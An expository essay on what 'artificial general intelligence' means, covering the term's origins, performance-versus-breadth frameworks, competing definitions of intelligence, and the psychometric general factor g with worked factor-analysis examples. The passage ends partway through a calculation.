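# General Intelligence and What "AGI" Means

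## Background: where the term AGI came from and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Some researchers think such systems already exist, others think nobody has built one yet, and a few think the term doesn't refer to anything. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how well a machine does a task with how many kinds of task it can do.

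The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes a system's level of performance from its generality by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do very little else. The early language models, programs that learned from large quantities of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. They could attempt a translation, a summary, a joke or a sum, but did most of these badly.

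### Level and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a classification based on performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the "range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (both definitions are quoted in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

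The second definition contains the first, and a little notation makes the consequence plain. Let T be a set of tasks, and let p(t) be the system's percentile among human performers on task t. Its breadth at level θ is the share of tasks on which it reaches that level:

B(θ) = (number of tasks t in T with p(t) ≥ θ) / (number of tasks in T)

As θ rises, B(θ) can only fall or stay the same. For the calculator, B(θ) is tiny at every level and hardly falls. For the early language model, it is large when θ is very low and close to zero by the time θ reaches the human median. Level and breadth are therefore distinct, but nobody can say how broad a system is without first choosing a level and a list of tasks. Two people who choose differently can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is general.

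The DeepMind scheme defines several levels of performance. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th. A "Superhuman" general system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

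The scheme is cruder on breadth, with only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. The objection seems right. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered several board games, so it is broader than a calculator but far narrower than a person. A two-way label classes both AlphaZero and the calculator as narrow.

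People who use "AGI" loosely differ on both how broad a system's abilities must be and how well it must perform. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This use of the term requires breadth but only a modest level of performance. One definition in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' collection instead requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean something like this.

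### How the name arose

The founders of AI aimed for general intelligence from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They asked for ten men and two months in the proposal, which is reproduced in the word-history entry *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025). In a speech published in 1958, Herbert Simon predicted that the problems machines could handle would, in the foreseeable future, be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) treats this remark as an early definition of general intelligence. In 1970 Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play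 office politics.

Researchers mostly built programs for one kind of problem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could not play checkers, as the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss pointed out on the podcast InTechnology. Voss thinks the intelligence in such projects belonged to the engineers, who worked out how a computer could play good chess. He makes the same criticism of the whole field in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). His criticism fits Deep Blue better than it fits AlphaGo, which learned much of its play but was still narrow.

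The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between military powers. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look wider than it is in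 Gubrud's draft.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and a second group arrived at the same phrase a few years later. Goertzel (2011), who was part of that group, describes how in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In "2002 or so", Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about approaches to powerful and broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but preferred it to the alternatives.

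The participants remember the term's origin differently. Goertzel named Legg again in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, but by 2020, in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he could say only that it was either Legg or Voss. Voss says that he, Legg and Goertzel coined the term together in 2002. Burnell and colleagues credit Legg alone and date the term to 2001. Legg co-wrote that paper, so it is not a neutral source, but it agrees with both of Goertzel's earlier accounts, and Legg is the most likely originator within the group. All sides accept that Gubrud used the term first, and Goertzel says he learned of this only after the group had adopted it.

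The group could have used "strong AI", as Ray Kurzweil already did for something similar, but Goertzel disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, since Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Philosophers had also already given "strong AI" a meaning to do with whether machines can have minds. "General intelligence" had a history too, in psychology, where it refers to g, or the general factor, the single statistical dimension that best summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. By Goertzel's account, the allusion to g was deliberate. The name therefore borrowed from a theory about differences between people, and nobody had yet investigated whether that theory carries over to machines.

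Gubrud had defined AGI by the work a machine could take over. The book instead required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers created it.

A research community formed around the name, with a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and a regular conference from 2008. Goertzel told MIRI that the workshop revealed that many AI researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject because they feared for their reputations. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the label as an attempt to recover the field's original goal. But Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those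 pursuing the real thing and those wasting their time. She says much of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the field advance.

Companies began using the term in about 2010. In August of that year, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, spoke at a San Francisco conference about approaches to building AGI, according to a magazine profile republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. OpenAI's 2018 charter then supplied the best-known commercial definition, which sets an economic test: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mitchell notes that over the same years, common definitions dropped physical tasks because robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs. Greasing a car, one of the abilities of Minsky's machine, was no longer required. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive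 tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

For a while the term also mattered in a contract. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, traces a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the two companies added a second trigger, a level of profit reportedly around $100 billion, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates, so Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and the revenue sharing to 2030, whatever OpenAI announces. The licence was therefore unaffected when OpenAI's president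 welcomed reporters to the age of AGI that September.

### Models, tests and agents

A few technical terms recur in arguments about whether a system is generally intelligent. A *model* is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numerical settings. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. In *training*, an algorithm repeatedly changes the settings so that the outputs score better on some objective. In *use*, the model computes outputs for new inputs, and the settings normally stay fixed.

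In the InTechnology interview, Voss calls a finished language model "read-only". New information can be supplied in the text the model receives or stored in a database outside it, but it does not change the model, and Voss concludes that such systems cannot become AGI. Voss's own company sells a rival approach. The description is accurate for a model with fixed settings, but the conclusion also assumes that picking up a new task from the text of a single session does not count as learning. People can reject that assumption and still accept Voss's account of how the models work.

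A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, programming exercises, or examinations designed for people. A high score is weaker evidence of ability if the answers were in the training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test questions that no system has seen. Mitchell also worries that a machine may pass an examination such as the bar exam without being able to do the other, untested things that a person with the same mark usually can.

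In a test, the *harness* is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools. It can greatly affect scores. Huxiu reports that scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, differed by up to 37 percentage points on the same questions, depending on the interface. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and partly because people use the whole system. They acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For comparisons with people, they propose giving both sides the same instructions and the same access to tools.

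An *agent* is anything that acts in an *environment*, meaning whatever it can observe and affect. In the standard formal framework, the agent receives an observation at each step, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the *reward*. For a chess program, the observation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A good agent chooses actions that give it a high expected total reward, where "expected" means averaged over possible outcomes according to their probabilities. The reward specifies a goal and does not imply pleasure. A language model that only completes text doesn't fit this framework well, but combining it with a harness that lets it run programs and feeds back the results makes an agent.

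One of the best-known definitions of intelligence, by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is based on this picture. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states it informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goertzel has reservations about this definition. In the AI Podcast Clips recording, he calls definitions in terms of expected reward "pathological in various ways" and prefers David Weinbaum's idea of a system that keeps revising and improving itself along with its environment, and need not maximise a single objective.

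### Three open questions

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether intelligence is one quantity or several abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to that literature. Correlations between human test scores are well established, but their cause remains uncertain. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", arguing that different problems need different abilities and that some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but the same changeable minds make them poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, a single number for a machine's intelligence may be more misleading than informative.

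Even if intelligence were a single underlying quantity, it would still be unclear whether "general" names a definite target. Goertzel conceded in 2011 that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problems than others. AGI must therefore mean "general enough", and a definition has to specify which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Gubrud, the 2002 group and OpenAI gave three different answers. The differences matter in practice when governments refer to AGI in their policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who took part in the original discussion of the name, thinks no regulation could fit all the definitions.

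The remaining question is which conclusions about risk depend on the answers to the other two. Gubrud's warning depends on them very little. He argued that the supply of people limits how fast a country can arm, and that machines able to do those people's jobs would remove the limit. That could happen whether intelligence is one ability or many, as long as the machines can do the jobs. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* claims that when two agents with conflicting goals differ significantly in intelligence, the more intelligent will typically win. This claim depends more on the answers, because it presupposes a scale on which to rank the two agents and a ranking that holds across the situations in which they might clash. If strength in one ability doesn't imply strength in others, one agent may win at persuasion and lose at engineering. The statistician I. J. Good avoided this difficulty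 in 1965 by describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would rank above humans on any scale, but predicting one is a much stronger claim than predicting a machine that is merely general.

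## Competing definitions of intelligence

Good's comparison doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but less extreme comparisons do. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Most equate intelligence with reaching goals, adapting and learning, reasoning, doing well on tests, or having several separate abilities.

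### Five families of definition

Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across their list. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with an environment, it relates to succeeding at a goal, and it depends on how well the individual copes when the goal or the environment changes. They combined these into an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals across many environments, which they also turned into a formula. The definition mentions no particular mental ability. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats reasoning, planning and learning as causes of success, and allows that a machine might succeed through abilities that people lack. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that a program for generating images often has no clear environment to act in. The user's request could be treated as the observation and the picture as the action, but somebody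 would still have to define success.

Other definitions put learning or adaptation first. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which rules out a system that has every answer in advance. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) also stress adaptive control in uncertain environments. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

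Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Legg and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson gave a fuller definition in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a 1994 statement for the Wall Street Journal that a scientific journal reprinted in 1997. She describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

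Fifty-two researchers signed the statement, and Legg and Hutter take it to represent a fairly mainstream view. The support looks a little weaker in Gottfredson's account of how she collected the signatures. She invited 131 academics, gave them no chance to revise the text, and had 100 replies by the deadline, 48 of them refusals. Only four of those who refused said they rejected the concept of general intelligence itself. But the statement had 25 items, including claims about heredity and racial groups, so neither the signatures nor the refusals measure support for the definition alone.

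In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring gave a narrower definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point for research. He had noticed that people keep roughly the same rank when they repeat a test, and nearly the same rank when they take a different one. Something common to the tests seemed to explain this. Boring compared it to power in physics, and special abilities to machines that use that power. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly, and Boring thought they had taken longer than others to acquire their skill.

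The obvious difficulty with Boring's definition is that it doesn't specify which tests are intelligence tests. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept something close to this in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014). In their model, a test score is just a weighted sum of item scores, and the choice between weighted sums depends mainly on how well each predicts other things.

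Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg both reject the idea that intelligence is a single narrow ability. Gardner thinks that people have several intelligences, each an ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. Legg and Hutter's survey lists seven: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, intrapersonal and interpersonal. Sternberg once divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. Legg and Hutter report that even he now considers this model outdated. He later defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life" within one's society. Legg and Hutter count this later definition among those that support their own, which seems fair because it allows for many goals without requiring many separate abilities.

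### Five cases

The differences between these definitions are easier to see when we apply them all to the same five cases. The first is a chess engine like Deep Blue, which plays superbly but learns nothing from its games. The second is an imaginary lookup table that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. The third is a person with amnesia who reasons well but cannot retain anything new for more than a few minutes. The fourth is a brilliant musician whose other abilities are ordinary. The fifth is a successful company with many employees.

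| Case | Goals across environments | Adaptation and learning | General reasoning | Test score | Gardner's intelligences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | None | No | No verdict | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Lookup table | High | Apparent only | No | High | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Amnesiac | High on short tasks, low on long ones | Low | Mostly intact | High | Mostly intact |
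| One exceptional skill | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Exceptional in one |
| Company | High | High | No | No verdict | Yes, on a literal reading |

The chess engine does badly on Legg and Hutter's definition because it succeeds in only one environment. Gottfredson's definition excludes it for a similar reason: its ability to plan is not a very general capability. Boring's definition does not apply to a machine that cannot take the tests, even if it excels at chess. Boring likewise argued that an animal's performance in a maze would count as a test of intelligence only if it correlated with the common factor. Gardner's wording, oddly, includes the engine, since many cultures value good chess.

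Legg and Hutter also object that computer chess is largely brute-force search. Their definition does not seem to support this complaint. By that definition, a brute-force search that reached its goals quickly in every environment would be as intelligent as anything could be.

The lookup table comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. After each new remark, it searches again using the whole conversation so far.

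Such a machine would need an absurd amount of storage. If the questioner can type any of N sentences at each turn, and the conversation has k turns, the table needs a reply for every possible history:

N + N² + … + Nᵏ

With only 1,000 possible sentences and 30 turns, this comes to more than 10⁹⁰ replies, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if the machine existed, it would get excellent marks on any typed test. Block argues that a larger table could control a robot in the same way, so it could reach goals in as wide a range of environments as a person can. It would even appear to learn. Someone could teach it a new game in the fifth minute and play against it in the tenth, because the programmers would have written replies for that conversation. Nothing in the machine would have changed except its record of what the questioner had typed.

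The amnesiac keeps five of the seven abilities that Gottfredson mentions and loses most of the two that concern learning. Since Gottfredson offers the list as examples, the amnesiac still looks intelligent by her definition, but barely intelligent by Woodrow's, which is the "capacity to acquire capacity". The amnesiac does better by Boring's definition because most standard tests consist of one-off problems and don't measure learning over days or weeks. A language model with fixed weights is somewhat similar to the amnesiac, so Voss's complaint about "read-only" models persuades only people who already consider learning central to intelligence.

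Gottfredson and Gardner could agree on every fact about the musician and still describe her differently. In her statement, Gottfredson classes special talents as useful traits with narrower application than general intelligence, and notes that some scholars choose to call them "intelligences". The dispute is partly about what to call these talents and partly empirical. If people who are good at one of Gardner's seven intelligences tend to be good at the others, the seven are less separate than he supposes.

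A company pursues profit in many markets and changes its products when customers change their minds, so it fits definitions based on goals or adaptation well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) likewise describes collective intelligence as achieving more through cooperation than an individual could. Gottfredson's definition requires a *mental* capability, so it would exclude the company unless the company has a mind in addition to those of its staff. Boring's definition relies on intelligence tests, which compare individuals with one another, so it does not settle whether the company is intelligent. The company fits Gardner's wording because it creates products that a culture values, but Gardner presumably did not intend this, since he drew his list from the structure of the human brain.

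### Three choices behind the verdicts

Many of these disagreements come from choices that people make, often without noticing, when they write a definition.

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it means someone's current abilities or their capacity to gain new ones. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but makes mistakes that the adult knows how to avoid. They think the issue is how much time to allow. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may be relying on experience, and someone who solves it by trying every possibility for years may not need much intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is learning and adapting as quickly as the problem permits. A person with a great capacity to learn may score badly on an ordinary test because they lack schooling. Psychologists have tried "dynamic" tests, in which the tester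 gives feedback after each problem and looks for improvement, but these cost more and leave more room for the tester's bias.

People also disagree about whether intelligence lies in behaviour or in the process that produces it. Block thinks the process matters, since the lookup table converses like a person yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". His other example is a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until someone discovers the method. A defender of behaviour could reply that more behaviour would expose Jones, because he would lose to a single opponent. The lookup table is harder to dismiss, because no question within its hour of conversation would expose it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour,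 not its inner processes.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022) replies that the laws of nature rule out a machine like Block's, and that an account of real systems can be useful even if it fails on this case. If the table is unintelligent, Block's example refutes the claim that intelligence is only a capacity for sensible behaviour. It gives much less reason to distrust behaviour as *evidence* of intelligence in systems that someone could actually build. A system that cannot store every answer has to work some of them out, although it may have stored more than a tester realises.

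Block's principle also applies to companies. He holds that a performance misleads to the degree that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system. A company that sells one brilliant employee's inventions echoes that employee's intelligence. A company whose results depend on how hundreds of people coordinate is harder to dismiss as an echo, because no single employee has the ability it displays.

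The remaining choice is whether to measure intelligence relative to people. The original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern scores instead place a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Both scores are relative to a human group. Legg and Hutter point out that a similar scale for machines would keep shifting as technology improved. Definitions that refer to current human abilities shift too. *On the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of Elaine Rich, who defined AI research as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Under that definition, a task stops being part of AI research once computers can do it as well as people.

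Coelho Mollo wants an account of intelligence that doesn't favour any one species, or biological systems over artificial ones. Block's view is compatible with this, although it depends on a system's internal processes. He excludes certain trivial processes but doesn't require human ones, so he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. But even with a species-neutral definition, someone has to choose the tasks used to measure intelligence. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so a visual test may underrate them. Legg and Hutter also remark that if success meant leaving many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

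*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) proposes judging definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the existing concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. These criteria can conflict. Boring's definition, for example, is simple and fairly exact because it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### One property, a cluster or a label

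Even a good definition leaves open what sort of thing intelligence is. It could be a single property, like height, that people have in different amounts. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, Serpico (2018) finds this view in much of behavioural genetics and psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, where researchers treat g as a general ability that influences performance on every test. If they are right, it makes sense to rank people on one scale, and increasing that ability would tend to improve performance on all the tests.

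Alternatively, intelligence could be a cluster of properties that usually occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this idea for kinds such as biological species, whose members need not share any one essential feature, so a tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. Boyd also required that some mechanism explain why the properties occur together. On this view, someone who reasons well will probably also plan well and learn quickly, but exceptions like the amnesiac are to be expected.

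If no mechanism holds the properties together, "intelligence" may be only a convenient label for several unrelated things. Serpico considers whether g is that mechanism, finds it too uncertain that g exists as a cause, and concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind. Two people with the same IQ may have quite different strengths and may have reached their scores in different ways. Serpico compares the search for genes for general intelligence to a search for genes for an animal's speed in escaping predators. The speed can be measured, but studying the separate traits that contribute to it would be more productive.

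*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates the difference between a common cause and a summary. Thermometers in different places give related readings because temperature causes them. An economic index goes up when many companies do well, but it summarises their success without causing it. Test scores that rise and fall together could fit either pattern.

Unusual individuals cannot settle whether intelligence is a single property either. The amnesiac and the musician show that a person can have some abilities without others, but a believer in a single property can say, in Boring's terms, that the amnesiac still has the power and has lost one of the machines. The important question is why the abilities usually occur together.

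Coelho Mollo offers a way to study intelligence before anyone knows what it is. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. "General" means appropriate in many circumstances, "flexible" means that the behaviour changes suitably when circumstances do, and "adaptive" means that it changes suitably in the light of past interactions. These properties are symptoms of intelligence rather than a strict definition, and they come in degrees. Deep Blue does not qualify because it chooses well only in chess. The musician qualifies easily on her ordinary abilities, while the amnesiac is weak on adaptiveness. A company can also qualify, since the account allows collective systems. Coelho Mollo is deliberately vague about borderline cases and does not claim that the four symptoms mark a natural kind.

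Mitchell's worry about machines that pass the bar exam depends on the difference between a cluster and a label. If a mechanism in human brains makes it safe to infer one ability from another, the inference may fail for a machine that works differently. Coelho Mollo's later paper, *AI-as-exploration* (2025), suggests that artificial systems could reveal building blocks of intelligence unlike those of humans and animals. The abilities of such systems might still cluster, but researchers would have to test the systems to find out which ones do.

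## The general factor in human test scores

Across a population, scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory, spatial reasoning and speed all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and g summarises it. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in six subjects. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. Spearman concluded that one general ability contributed to all six.

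### Extracting g from test scores

To obtain g, a psychologist gives a battery of tests to many people and rescales the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The psychologist then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and arranges the results in a table called the correlation matrix. Finally, a statistical procedure finds the one dimension that best summarises the table.

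Suppose that a battery has four tests and that every pair correlates at 0.3:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Test 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by choosing larger weights. These four tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of ½, and the variance of the sum is

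(½)² × (4 + 12 × 0.3) = 1.9

The 4 comes from the variances of the four tests, and 12 × 0.3 comes from the six pairs, each counted twice. The value 1.9 is the largest *eigenvalue* of the table. The other three eigenvalues are 0.7 each, and all four add up to 4, the total variance. The first principal component therefore accounts for 1.9/4, or 47.5%, of the variance.

*Factor analysis* starts instead from a hypothesis about how the scores arise. In the one-factor model, a person's score on test i is

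xᵢ = λg + uᵢ

Here g is the person's standing on the common factor, λ is the test's *loading* on that factor, and uᵢ is whatever is specific to the test, including luck. The specific parts do not correlate with g or with one another, so two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is λ × λ, or λ². Since the correlation is 0.3, λ is about 0.55, and the common factor accounts for 30% of the variance of each test.

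The two percentages differ because the principal component is a sum of actual scores, and each score brings its peculiar part with it. For n tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

r + (1 − r)/n

In the example, this is 0.3 + 0.175. With 20 tests instead of four, the second term would shrink to 0.035. Four uncorrelated tests would still have a first component that accounts for 25% of the variance, so a figure for the "variance explained by g" is hard to interpret without knowing the method and the number of tests. Personality measures also have a dominant dimension. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites figures of 41% to 64% for the general factor in cognitive tests and 40% to 50% for the one in personality measures.

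Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. Finding a general factor in this weak sense only restates the positive manifold. Spearman's model predicts something more. If g is all that the tests have in common, then for any four tests

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

apart from sampling error. Spearman's own data come close. The correlation of French with mathematics times that of English with music is 0.34, and the correlation of French with music times that of English with mathematics is 0.36. Larger batteries fit less well, because similar tests form clusters. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of mentally rotating shapes, and a single factor cannot reproduce that.

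### Fluid, crystallized and other abilities

Psychologists describe these clusters by adding broad abilities between g and the individual tests. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, distinguished *fluid* ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized* ability, which is the use of acquired knowledge and skill. Finding the rule behind a series of abstract figures mainly requires fluid ability, and defining words mainly requires crystallized ability. Cattell's "investment" hypothesis was that people build crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to what their culture offers them to learn. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized ability tends to keep improving.

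The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, extends this into a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, working memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. g is usually at the top, although Horn's version stopped at the broad abilities. Some proposed AGI scores take their list of abilities from this hierarchy.

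The top level comes from a second round of factor analysis, on the correlations between the broad abilities. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, fitted such a model to tests of three abilities. The loadings on g were 0.27 for perceptual speed, 0.54 for memory of events and lists, and 1.00 for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Under this model, speed and memory should correlate at only 0.27 × 0.54, or about 0.15. In this battery, the "general" factor was therefore the same as working memory and only weakly related to speed. Other studies similarly find that g and fluid ability are hard to tell apart.

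Psychologists disagree about whether the broad scores are worth reporting once a person's overall score is known. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposing groups of researchers. One group uses models in which g acts directly on every test and the broad abilities account only for what remains, and finds that the broad scores add almost nothing. The other places the broad abilities between g and the tests, and finds that some of them help to predict reading, writing or mathematics even after allowing for g. The choice of model seems to largely determine the conclusion, so McGrew and colleagues analysed test scores of people aged 9 to 19 using network analysis, which assumes no general factor. The main CHC abilities still appeared as groups of closely linked tests, with working memory and control of attention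 near the centre of the network.

### Differences between people and capacities within them

All these calculations use differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations to analyse and no g, yet each person could reason as well as before. So g cannot simply be the capacity to reason. McGrew and colleagues compare it to an engine's horsepower, which results from several systems working together and is not a part of the engine.

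A correlation between test scores across people does not show that the tested skills share a process within each person's mind. In a town with one good school and one bad one, children at the good school would learn more words and more arithmetic, so the two scores would correlate across the town. The common factor would be the school, even if each child learned words and arithmetic through entirely separate processes. The same caution applies to factor analyses of AI models, where each model takes the place of a person.

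Schmiedek and colleagues tested whether the pattern between people also holds within each person from day to day. They gave 101 adults aged 20 to 31 nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. This let them calculate a correlation matrix for each person, showing whether a good day for one task was also a good day for the others. These matrices differed from one another and from the matrix for differences between people, and g was much weaker in them. After the researchers removed gradual trends such as improvement with practice, perceptual speed was no longer positively related to the general factor. They also used the correlations between people to predict how well each person would do on one task from the same day's results on the other eight. For almost all the tasks, this worked no better than guessing the person's own average.

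The study is strong evidence against treating g as a description of how an individual mind works. It is weaker evidence against a common cause, because a cause that stays constant for six months cannot produce day-to-day changes. Genetic differences, for example, might make one person better than another at all nine tasks without contributing to either person's good and bad days.

### One common cause

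Spearman explained g by proposing that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task uses. Later researchers have proposed more concrete candidates, such as the speed of information processing, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. In these explanations, someone with more of the resource does better at every task, and tests that depend on it more have higher loadings on g.

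Supporters of g can point out that it is one of the best predictors psychologists have of differences in education, work, health and length of life. About half the variance in test performance is also stable from age 11 to about age 80, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. And g does not depend much on the choice of tests, provided that the battery is varied. The psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported in 2004 that the general factors from different broad batteries were practically identical.

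These results rule out the idea that g is an accident of one set of questions. They do less to show that it is a single cause. A total of many separate useful abilities would also predict success at school, and would be stable if the abilities were. The agreement between batteries follows largely from the positive manifold itself. Suppose that two batteries have 20 tests each, and that all 40 tests correlate at 0.3. The total score on one battery then correlates with the total on the other at

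(400 × 0.3) / (20 + 380 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

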